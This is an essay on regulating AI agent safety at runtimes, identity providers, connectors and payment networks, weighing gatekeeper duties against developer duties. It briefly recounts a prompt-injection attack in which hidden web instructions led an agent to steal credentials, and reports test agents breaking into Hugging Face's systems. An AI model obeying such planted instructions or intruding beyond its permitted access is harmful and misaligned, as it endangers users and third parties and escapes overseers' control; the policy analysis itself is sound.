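# Regulating AI safety through agent runtimes and access points instead of model developers

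## How an AI agent acts and where the law can step in

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other software as well as producing text. It may answer an email, change an entry in a customer database or buy a train ticket. Every agent contains a model, the trained program that generates the agent's next step. The model developer is the company that trained the model and decides whether and how to release it. Most laws on advanced AI place their safety duties on that company. The alternative is to place some of those duties on the services an agent needs in order to act: the software that runs it, the services that confirm its identity, and the interfaces that connect it to email, shops, banks and databases.

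Regulating agent runtimes and access points makes some engineering sense, because a model that isn't connected to other systems can only produce text. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Lazar, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the world needs external protocols and systems to shape how agents deal with institutions and other actors. A single task passes through nearly all of these systems. A legislator who wants to attach duties to them has to know which firms run them and what those firms can notice or prevent.

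### One booking, layer by layer

Suppose a woman in Chicago tells her agent to find a return flight to Lisbon in May for less than $900, book it and a hotel for three nights, and pay with her card.

The model receives all this as text, along with a list of the tools available to it. Some of the text it produces in return takes the form of a tool call, which is a single request to act in outside software, here a search for flights on certain dates. A tool call is only structured text and has no effect unless other software carries it out. If the developer hosts the model on its own servers, its staff and filters can check what goes in and what comes out. The developer can train the model to decline certain tasks, and it can close the account of a customer who abuses it. It can't see what happens to a request after it leaves the servers, except for what comes back as the next input. If the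 model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines, the developer can't see any part of the errand and has no customer account to close.

The tool call then goes to the agent runtime, the software that runs the agent. The runtime passes the model's requests to tools, holds the agent's permissions and keeps logs. It may belong to the model developer, to a separate company that sells a travel assistant, or to the woman herself if she has installed free software on her laptop. Its operator has the fullest view of the errand, from the original instruction through every call and answer. The operator can block a call, cap the spending, or hold the purchase until the woman confirms it.

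A statute could require much of runtimes that common tools do not yet do. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026) describes a control layer between the model and the application that must monitor the agent while it runs, be able to intervene, and take account of the history of many steps. Cruz finds that most existing systems fall short of this standard. Frameworks that chain tools together mostly execute the plan as written, and monitoring products record failures but do not prevent them. The one system that Cruz counts as meeting all three conditions manages the agent's memory, which has more to do with reliability than with stopping a harmful purchase.

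Before the runtime can read the woman's calendar or use her airline account, each service needs proof of who is asking. An identity provider confirms who a user or agent is and issues credentials that other services accept. Large technology companies run the most familiar ones, which are behind the "sign in with" buttons on other companies' websites. The woman logs in and approves a list of permissions, and the provider issues a token, a string of characters that grants those permissions, usually for a limited time. The provider learns who requested access, to which service and when, but little or nothing about what the agent then does. It can refuse, narrow or revoke the token, and if it suspends the woman's login, the agent loses access to every service that relies on that login. Tokens commonly identify the user and the runtime's software, though several proposals would give each agent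 its own identifier.

A connector, the interface through which a runtime reaches an outside service or data source, then puts the request into a form the airline's computers accept. The airline may run the connector, or the runtime company may, or some third firm that links hundreds of services. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. The operator can read each request to that one service and each reply, generally without the instruction that lay behind them. It can allow searches and forbid purchases, limit the number of requests, or shut out a particular runtime. (Some agents do without connectors and click through ordinary web pages in a browser, as a person would.)

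The airline receives a passenger's name, a credential and a card number. It may have to guess whether it is dealing with a person or a program, especially when the agent uses a browser. It can decline the sale, ask for further proof or cancel the ticket. The last parties involved are the bank that issued the card, the card network and the airline's payment processor. They can see the merchant, the amount and the time, so they know that the woman's card is about to pay an airline $870, but not whether she asked for a flight to Lisbon. They can decline the charge within seconds, and the bank can often reverse it weeks later if she disputes it.

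The knowledge of what an agent is doing and the power to stop it sit at different points in this chain. The payment company can very reliably block a payment but has almost no context for it. The runtime has that context, but if it runs on the user's own laptop, there may be nobody whom a regulator could hold to a duty.

The difference matters when an agent is attacked. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how attackers hid instructions in a website, and Google's Antigravity agent, on reading the page, stole user credentials and code and sent them out. If the hotel's page contained similar instructions, the model would read them along with the room rates and might follow them, whatever its training. The runtime could catch a tool call that sends a passport number to an address unrelated to travel. The identity provider could have limited the damage in advance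 by issuing a token with narrower permissions. The bank would notice nothing unless a charge followed.

A chokepoint is a layer that few firms run and that agents must pass through to act. A gatekeeper is a firm that runs a chokepoint and can admit or refuse agents. Card networks look like chokepoints, at least for card purchases. Runtimes look much less like chokepoints, because anyone with some skill can write one.

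### What present law asks of model developers

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Every provider of such a model must give the firms that build on it enough information to understand well what it can and cannot do. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have additional duties. Article 51 presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that place it in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to test it, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

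A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the duties in detail, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, the Code requires these providers to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must also test models as parts of larger systems with tools, and restrict or withhold a model whose risks they find unacceptable. The Act applied the model duties from August 2025 and allowed the European Commission to fine providers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

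California's statute, SB 53, has a higher threshold and requires less. It applies from 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model, or begun to, and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. It must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent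 danger. The statute leaves the content of the safety measures largely to the company.

A "catastrophic" risk here is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A stolen passport number and a wasted $870 fall far below these thresholds.

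New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), match California's nearly word for word, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The two laws differ in enforcement. The New York State Senate's amending bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York also comes close to requiring registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Registration opened in November 2026, and on 17 November the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the Act, according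 to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law, which is expected to start in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

All these thresholds count the operations used in training, on the assumption that the count tracks what a model can do. That assumption has weakened. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is comparable with the count in the two statutes. A company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, but its models below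 the threshold are not frontier models in California or New York, and the duty to publish a transparency report does not cover them. The European threshold is ten times lower and will cover more of them. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the state's definition.

It is uncertain whether the state laws will survive. Congress could preempt (override) them with federal law, but as of December 2026 it has not. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would suspend state laws for three years. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Democrats will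 hold both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but considers a federal standard possible.

The draft federal bill would suspend state laws related to AI *development*, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A state law about runtimes or connectors might fall outside the suspension, depending on the final text and how courts interpret it.

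### What it asks of everyone else

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act puts duties on runtimes, identity providers or connectors as such. The AI Act also recognises roles further down the supply chain than the model provider. These are the system provider, such as a company that sells a travel assistant, and the deployer, such as a travel agency whose staff use the assistant at work. An identity provider or a card network does not take on any of these roles merely because an agent uses its service.

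Gardhouse and colleagues examined how the Act distributes responsibility for misuse, by which they mean criminals running their own agents or hijacking other people's. They found that the Act's most specific and demanding duties fall on providers of systemic-risk models. Actors closer to deployment mostly have only general duties on robustness, cybersecurity and risk management, which are aimed at traditional product risks.

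Most of these general duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, a category built around eight areas of use such as education and the administration of justice. An assistant sold only for booking travel would probably fall outside this category. A general assistant might be included, because draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 count a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses throughout its materials. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

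The arrangement may be partly an oversight, but there is also a reason for it. Gardhouse and colleagues think model providers have far more leverage over misuse than deployers do, because providers decide when to release a new capability and who gets access to it. But for making sure agents perform as their users intend, they think the deployer is perhaps the actor most able to control an agent in use, through its choice of tools and permissions, and they find the Act's light demands on deployers concerning. They also say filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, and much less well when harm builds up over a long sequence of actions across several tools. In the Lisbon errand, the runtime's operator is best placed to follow such a sequence.

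Whether a safety duty could move from model developers to the other layers, and would work better there, may depend on the duty. For example, a developer on another continent is poorly placed to notice that one customer's agent has started to buy forty tickets, but nobody expects a card network to test a model for knowledge of pathogens.

The law can require gatekeepers to turn agents away, or limit their power to do so. A duty to refuse requires a gatekeeper to block agents or actions that fail a safety rule, while a duty to serve requires it to admit all who meet stated conditions, including rivals. Suppose the company that runs the main connector to the airlines also sells its own AI travel agent. A duty to refuse would give the company a plausible excuse to shut out competing agents. Adding a duty to serve would remove that excuse, but the company may then have to admit an agent it honestly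 distrusts, and it would risk a penalty both for admitting an unsafe agent and for refusing one that qualifies.

In principle, the two duties are compatible, because a gatekeeper must refuse only the agents the law specifies and serve all others. That requires a test precise enough for a gatekeeper to apply and a court to check. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the AI Act's measures of accuracy and consistency are poorly suited to agents, because many of the tasks people give them have no single correct result.

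## Sorting hazards between model developers and chokepoints

A regulator who wants to place safety duties on chokepoints must first decide which hazards can be controlled there. Lawyers faced a similar problem long before AI, because the law sometimes holds one person liable for failing to stop another's misconduct. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should do this to people who neither commit the misconduct nor gain most from it, but who might be able to prevent it. Examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people with no legal right to work.

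### Four conditions for a gatekeeper duty

Kraakman argues that a duty on such people is likely to succeed only when four conditions hold:

1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that the law can realistically impose on wrongdoers fail to deter it.
2. Private incentives to police the misconduct are missing or too weak.
3. Gatekeepers can prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
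4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Suppose a government fines employers who hire workers without papers, because threatening the workers has little effect and an employer who wants cheap labour has no reason of its own to turn them away. Checking papers is easy if forgeries are rare. But if every third employer ignores the rule, a worker whom one employer rejects will find a job with another, and the fines will mostly change where people work.

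The condition on prevention is hard to meet because a gatekeeper can only withhold something the wrongdoer needs. An auditor who refuses to sign a company's accounts can stop it from selling shares to the public, unless a laxer auditor will sign them.

Weak deterrence and weak incentives are reasons to want a gatekeeper duty, but they don't show that the duty would work. For example, if the police rarely catch swindlers who use AI agents, help from payment companies would be welcome. The companies would still need to be able to tell a swindle from a legitimate purchase.

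Kraakman's idea of a gatekeeper covers model developers as well as the firms that run chokepoints. A developer is a gatekeeper when a customer misuses its model, because it can close the customer's account. If the developer's own carelessness causes the harm, the developer is the wrongdoer, and the obvious remedy is to penalise it directly. Much of the dispute over whether to place duties on developers or on chokepoints is therefore about which gatekeeper is best placed to act.

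Regulators in other industries already make private firms do this sort of policing. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes rules under which firms must reserve a contractual right to inspect the businesses they deal with, and must pressure or punish those that break the law. Under a similar rule, a connector company would have to inspect the runtimes that send it requests. Van Loo thinks the method is promising for regulators with few resources, but warns that a poor design gives the enforcing firm broad authority without accountability.

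### Models, uses or companies

The debate over AI law has mostly been about whether legal duties should depend on a property of the model, its use, or the kind of company that built it. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, a February 2026 essay in IEEE Spectrum, proposes enforcing rules on use at app stores, cloud services, identity layers and payment systems, several of which are chokepoints or close to it. The proposal is appealing because a model can spread around the world as a file, but a purchase or a login goes through a firm that has an address and usually a licence that can be revoked.

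A commentary in Fortune (2026) gives a practical reason to look at how AI systems are used. A regulator who certified a system before release would have to consider every context in which it might operate and every tool it might use, including some that don't exist yet. The commentary proposes continuous evaluation in the real world instead of one-time certification.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a deeper argument that would hold even if tests were much better. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into clicking a harmful link. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are on a linked page. Nothing in the text is malicious, and the criminal does not need to show the model the harmful page. A developer could ensure that its model never wrote a phishing email only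 by making it refuse to write any emails. Further training would not help, because the model lacks information it would need to judge the request. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be at the places where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

This is a good argument for moving defences out of the model, but it doesn't show that a runtime or a connector has the missing information. An email connector can check a link against a list, but a card network can't, and it would learn nothing from the email even if it could read it. The argument is also about deliberate misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents and to attacks that hide instructions in what a model reads. They also make exceptions for material such as sexual images of children, which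 is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

Agents have since made phishing somewhat easier for model developers to detect. If one agent writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords, the model has processed every part of the scheme, and its developer has a fair chance of catching it. But a careful criminal can still divide the work between several accounts.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements for either side don't help. An advantage of acting at the model level is that a change made in training carries over to every later use, including uses that no legislator thought of. Some dangers also begin in the model. If training has made a model prone to deceive, its users will generally have little ability to notice.

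That last point comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They nevertheless think the main trigger for regulation should be the large frontier company itself, rather than a model or its use.

Their case against model triggers is mainly against counting training operations. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That month OpenAI released a preview of o1, which gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from spending longer on each question. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding but that the bill would almost certainly not have covered.

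The count is also hard to define. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and a statute has to specify whether the total includes those operations. It also has to specify how to count training that fails and restarts from an earlier point, or that continues after release. Two states could answer differently, and companies would have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold.

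Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 fell below 10^26 operations makes this worry concrete. Many took "considerably less", according to a passage that backslashN quotes. A reply to backslashN's post points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded 10^26. If they did, a compute trigger may catch the most powerful models but miss capable ones just below them.

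Model triggers might work with a better measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. A legal threshold based on loss alone would therefore miss any gains from that stage, which may be large for agents.

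A trigger could refer to dangerous abilities directly rather than through a proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not testing their models. A company that never tests whether its model deceives people will never find that the law applies to it. A chokepoint duty can create the same problem, because a gatekeeper that is liable only for what it knows has a reason to keep poor logs.

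The Carnegie paper is equally critical of use triggers. Its main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users other than small businesses to write impact assessments and risk plans for AI systems that had a "material impact" on a consumer's access to jobs, loans and similar opportunities. On the paper's reading, an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

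That criticism is weaker against chokepoints, because a duty on a few card networks and identity providers doesn't fall on the employer. The paper's other objections to use triggers also apply to chokepoints. Legislators would still have to foresee which uses will be dangerous, and a payment company is no better than an employer at finding a fault introduced in training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a law covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare frontier AI developers to banks rather than drug manufacturers, because a developer's conduct changes the risk from week to week. American law regulates many banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug law regulates each product because a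 drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of its manufacturer's later conduct.

Such a trigger would be easy to apply today. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that pays for serving customers, but at this rate the company would exceed the threshold even if only a twentieth of the total went to research, regardless of the training of any particular Claude model.

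A company might try to split its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already look past such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that an attempt would be easy to notice because there are so few firms at the frontier. They are less confident about what happens if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer.

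California and New York combine tests of revenue and compute. The Carnegie paper describes this general kind of hybrid as a sensible intermediate step.

The proposal would regulate developers, though, and a $1 billion research threshold would not cover a card network that trains no large models. A law on chokepoints would need its own measure of size, perhaps the number of tool calls a firm handles, and a list of hazards that those firms can address.

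### Six hazards

The table applies Kraakman's conditions to six hazards. The prevention and detection columns refer to the firms that run agent runtimes, identity services, connectors and payment systems. The entries are judgments, and some could change as technology develops.

| Hazard | Do direct penalties fail to deter? | Are private incentives too weak? | Can these firms prevent it, whatever the alternatives? | Can they detect it at reasonable cost? | Where a duty fits best |
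|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour inside a lab before release | Only if the harm could exceed the developer's assets | Yes | No | No | Developer |
| Theft of model weights | Yes | Partly: the developer loses an asset, but strangers bear the later harm | No | No | Developer and whoever stores the weights |
| Dangerous instructions given as plain text | Yes, for the gravest crimes | Yes | No | Only if they also host the model | Developer or host |
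| Fraud by agents | Often | Partly: it depends on who bears the loss | Often for card payments, less elsewhere | Partly | Payment firms, identity providers and runtimes |
| Intrusion by agents into others' systems | Yes for criminals, less so for honest operators | Yes | Only if the wrongdoer did not choose the runtime | Partly | Whoever operates the runtime |
| Misuse of downloaded models | Often | Yes | Only if the misuse needs an outside service | Rarely | Developer before release, chokepoints for some uses after it |

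### Inside the developer's walls

Before release, a developer runs a new model in its own runtime with credentials it issues itself, so no outside connector or identity provider need be involved. A cloud company that rents out the machines can see how much computing the developer uses, but normally not what the model is doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* opens by conceding that the world can't see what goes on in these companies. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the kind of access its own risk assessment teams have. A legislator could make such access compulsory, but the duty would fall on the developer.

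There is also less need for a gatekeeper here, because the developer is easy to find and usually rich enough to pay a fine, so a direct penalty has a reasonable chance of influencing it. The exception is a disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer, because it has no financial reason to care about damage beyond what it can pay.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under internal evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A law whose duties began with commercial deployment would have missed the incident, since OpenAI was only testing the agents. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53, California's law on AI developers, also did not apply, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, calls a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it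 after the intrusion, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

European law has a similar gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines whether the incident would count as "serious" under the Act's definition. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure, and "serious harm to property" appears to mean damage to physical objects. LawAI adds that the European Commission has recognised that this definition fits frontier models poorly, and that its guidelines work around the problem for cybersecurity.

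The incident is a good argument for duties on what a developer does, whether or not it has released anything. It does not rule out a duty on runtimes, because OpenAI was running the agents as well as developing the models. A statute covering everyone who *operates* a runtime would have applied to OpenAI, though one covering only companies that *offer* a runtime to customers would probably not have applied to the test. A drafter could easily choose the narrower wording by accident, since most consumer law covers things firms sell.

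Chokepoints are even less useful against the theft of weights, because a thief who copies the file can run the model on private machines without going through any gatekeeper. Penalties won't deter a foreign intelligence service. The developer has a strong commercial reason to protect the file, but the harm a thief later does with it falls on other people, so the developer may protect it less well than the public would want. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two closely related failures: a company may guard a valuable algorithm badly, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Neither rules about the properties of models nor rules about connectors would cover these failures.

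### Text and downloaded models

When a person asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen, the danger is in the answer itself. The model makes no tool call, so a connector has nothing to block, and an identity provider learns at most that someone logged in. The company hosting the model, which may or may not be the developer, can see the conversation.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even the host can do much by refusing individual requests, since most of what a bioterrorist would ask is ordinary biology. They also pointed out that the information was already on the internet, and that the hard steps were obtaining materials, culturing cells and spreading the result. The comparison with the internet may be out of date, because they made it in March 2024 and models have improved enormously since. Their point about ordinary biology holds up better, because a user can hide the purpose of a question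 from a strong model as well as from a weak one. If the physical steps are still the hard part, sellers of laboratory supplies may be useful gatekeepers, but no rule about AI agents would apply to them.

A host is more likely to detect misuse if it reviews an account's history. Hundreds of questions can form a pattern that a single question does not, and an analyst has time to study them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor for misuse and report it. In Kraakman's terms, this makes misconduct easier to detect but lets some of it through. Monitoring is therefore better suited to a long fraud than to a single answer that could help kill thousands of people.

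A model on a private machine has no such host, so its developer can act only before publishing the weights. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in a test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. Only a developer could have taken this measure, because no one further along the chain decides what a model learns in training.

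The effect was modest. The released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored higher on the same test, at 85.7%, so an attacker could download that model instead.

Narayanan and Kapoor would judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already get. On this one test, Kimi without the cuts would have added about five percentage points to the best rival's score, and with the cuts it added nothing. Moonshot's restraint did some good by that standard, but it could not undo what DeepSeek had already released. Kraakman's condition about alternatives is therefore a problem for developer duties too, because a law that binds one developer works best when its rivals have to take the same care.

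Once people have downloaded a model, chokepoints can catch only the misuse that passes through them. If someone uses Kimi to buy goods with stolen cards, the order still has to go through the card network, which can catch it regardless of which model wrote it. Writing malware at home with Kimi requires no connector, so chokepoints can't catch it.

### Intrusion and fraud

A connector checks the permissions of whoever requests access through it. An intruder typically tries to get around this check by exploiting a software flaw or using someone else's password. Identity providers can help with stolen credentials by issuing tokens with narrow permissions and revoking those that turn up in unexpected places, but they can do little about a flaw that lets an agent in without a token. The runtime's operator can see more, because the agent's outgoing calls pass through the runtime.

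How much a duty on runtimes would achieve depends largely on whose agent it is. A criminal who sets out to break into a hospital will choose a runtime that does no safety checks, or write one. But an attacker who hijacks a travel agency's assistant has to use the runtime the agency chose, and the agency wants that runtime to be safe. The same is true when nobody intends harm and an agent goes too far in pursuing its task. In both cases the alternatives that worried Kraakman exist, but the person who picks the runtime has no wish to use them.

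Regulators should therefore expect runtime duties to work better against hijacking and accidents than against determined criminals. Reducing hijacking and accidents is a narrower goal than "AI safety", but it covers some of the problems ordinary users of agents are likely to face.

Detecting harmful activity can be hard because legitimate work can look the same to a runtime. A runtime can easily record repeated attempts to log in to a server the user never mentioned, and these are fairly good evidence that something is wrong. However, a security company testing a client's defences makes exactly the same calls with the client's permission. The runtime would need to confirm that permission, or it would obstruct the people who find flaws before criminals do.

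Fraud is the most promising of the six hazards for a chokepoint, because a fraudster usually needs to move money and often has to use a regulated firm to do it. But how well fraud meets the four conditions depends on the type of fraud. If an agent buys phones with stolen card numbers, the bank or the merchant commonly bears the loss and already has a good reason to look for fraud, so a new legal duty may add little. If an agent persuades a pensioner to send a bank transfer, the pensioner has authorised the payment and may have to bear the loss, so the bank has less reason to intervene. The bank also has weaker evidence of fraud, because the transfer may look like a customer paying a builder.

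Email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses have become fairly good over a couple of decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor note. Providers improved them because customers dislike receiving fraudulent mail. A regulator could leave alone services that already have this kind of incentive and concentrate on firms that see fraud pass through their systems but lose nothing by it. A connector company that is paid for each tool call may be one such firm.

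When an agent swindles a pensioner, the best evidence may be outside the bank. If a company operates the agent's runtime, it has a record of how the agent won the pensioner's trust. But swindlers who knew that such companies had to check for scams would have a reason to run agents on their own computers, and those who found bank transfers blocked might ask for cryptocurrency or gift cards. A regulator would need to know how many swindlers would use these workarounds.

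## Testing whether a chokepoint can be bypassed

Displacement is the share of blocked activity that comes back by a route the law doesn't cover. Before a rule takes effect, a regulator can make a fair estimate of displacement by studying the layer it would regulate, though nobody can know the exact share in advance.

A regulator can closely inspect a layer of four firms, but not one of four thousand. Even a layer with few firms isn't a chokepoint if agents can bypass it, so the regulator also needs to know what share of agent activity passes through it. That share is harder to find out than the number of firms, because the firms hold most of the figures.

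Whether a chokepoint can be bypassed also depends on how easily users can leave. A company that has spent a year linking an agent to its payroll won't switch because of one blocked tool call, but a student with a laptop could install a free runtime in an evening. Leaving is easier if the layer uses an open protocol, a published standard that anyone may implement, because new software will work with everyone else's from the start. But people don't always leave when they can. Anyone may run an email server, but most people rely on a few large companies because running one is a chore.

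### A measure of what a gate achieves

Call a gatekeeper's legally required check a gate. A simple formula estimates how much harm it prevents:

reduction in harm = c × b × (1 − d)

Here c is the share of the harmful activity that passes through the gate, b is the share of that activity the gate stops, and d is displacement. A gate may handle 95% of all agent purchases but only a small share of the fraudulent ones, so a firm's market share can be a poor guide to c.

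Two cases with invented numbers illustrate the formula. The first is careless use, such as when a shopkeeper's agent pays a fake invoice. Suppose 80% of such accidents pass through the gate, the gate stops 90% of those, and 30% of what it stops happens anyway by another route. The reduction is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.50, or half the harm. The second case is determined attackers. Suppose only 30% of their activity passes through the gate, which again stops 90% of it, but 80% of what it stops happens anyway by another route. The reduction is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.05, or 5% of the harm.

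The gate is equally accurate for careless users and attackers. Making it perfect would raise the share of attackers' harm it removes only from 0.05 to 0.06, whereas cutting displacement from 80% to 60% would double that share. A regulator mainly worried about attackers should therefore put more effort into closing other routes than demanding better filters. The overall reduction depends on who causes the harm: the gate would remove about 28% if careless users and attackers each caused half of it, but about 10% if attackers caused nine-tenths.

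The formula is crude because it counts an attack that moves elsewhere as no less harmful, although the attacker may have had to accept a weaker model or a slower method. It also leaves out the harm done by blocking legitimate activity.

A regulator can estimate c roughly from police files and incident reports, but should do so before announcing the rule, because some people will leave as soon as they hear of it. It can estimate b from test attacks, and could also use robustness ratings of runtime controls. Displacement is the hardest of the three to measure, because a gatekeeper can report how many purchases it blocked but can't know how many of them happened anyway. The regulator would have to look at the total number of victims, or compare a state that adopts the rule with a similar one that doesn't.

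### Several gates on one route

A legislator might try to compensate for a gate that misses some attacks by adding more gates. Suppose the law puts gates at the runtime, the identity provider and the connector, and each one alone has the same figures as in the attackers case. Each gate then stops 27% of attacks (0.3 × 0.9) before displacement. If the gates were independent, an attacker who avoided one would be no more likely than anyone else to avoid the next, and the three together would stop 1 − 0.73³, or 61%.

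But attackers who avoid one of these three gates will often avoid the other two. For example, someone can run a free runtime at home and let it click through websites in a browser where they are already logged in. This requires no commercial runtime, new token or connector. If 70% of attacks take that route, the three gates together can stop at most 30%, and the first gate alone already stops 27%. If 80% of the blocked attacks then move to another route, adding the second and third gates raises the overall reduction from 5.4% to at most 6.0%. If avoiding each gate were independent of avoiding the others, the reduction would be about 12%.

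A second gate is much more valuable if it covers something that people who avoid the first still need, such as a card network.

### Who runs the layers now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini families of models. The software around the models was more varied. Nine of the 30 agents let users choose among model providers, and seven had runtimes with publicly available code, while the other 23 were fully closed. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol, the open standard for connectors, though companies often promoted their own connectors over open ones.

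This weakens the case for moving duties away from model developers, because by these figures the model layer is the most concentrated. Because the standard is open, someone could also write a new connector even if a law bound today's connector companies. But the airline or bank it connects to could refuse to deal with it, so a rule applied there may be harder to bypass.

The Index also suggests that identity checks would currently miss many agents. Only seven of the 30 agents had published stable identifiers and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so that websites could verify their source. A few large companies run the "sign in with" services, but an agent working inside its owner's logged-in browser looks like the owner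 to those services.

Staufer and colleagues counted products rather than usage and relied on public information. They also left out frameworks that require programming skill, which are among the tools a determined attacker would choose. The Index therefore describes convenient routes better than obscure ones.

In an August survey, 162 enterprises named their main platform for building agents (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). OpenAI had 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic 11%, so a regulator could reach about two-thirds of these enterprises through three firms. But many use more than one platform. Of the 45 that had Anthropic's, only 17 called it their main one. A company with a second platform already installed can switch quickly.

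Coding agents look far more concentrated by one measure. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 83% of visible agent output on public GitHub to Anthropic's Claude Code, and 94% to the top three agents. These are not market shares, because the count uses different units for different agents and covers only public work that can be traced to an agent. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly. Bogdanov's *AI Coding Agents*, which describes the same survey, reports that Claude Code was the main AI coding tool for only 31%. Adoption of OpenAI's Codex had grown from 3% in January to 16%. Because a product can gain that many users in about half a year, a law should define the kind of service it covers instead of listing the current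 leading firms.

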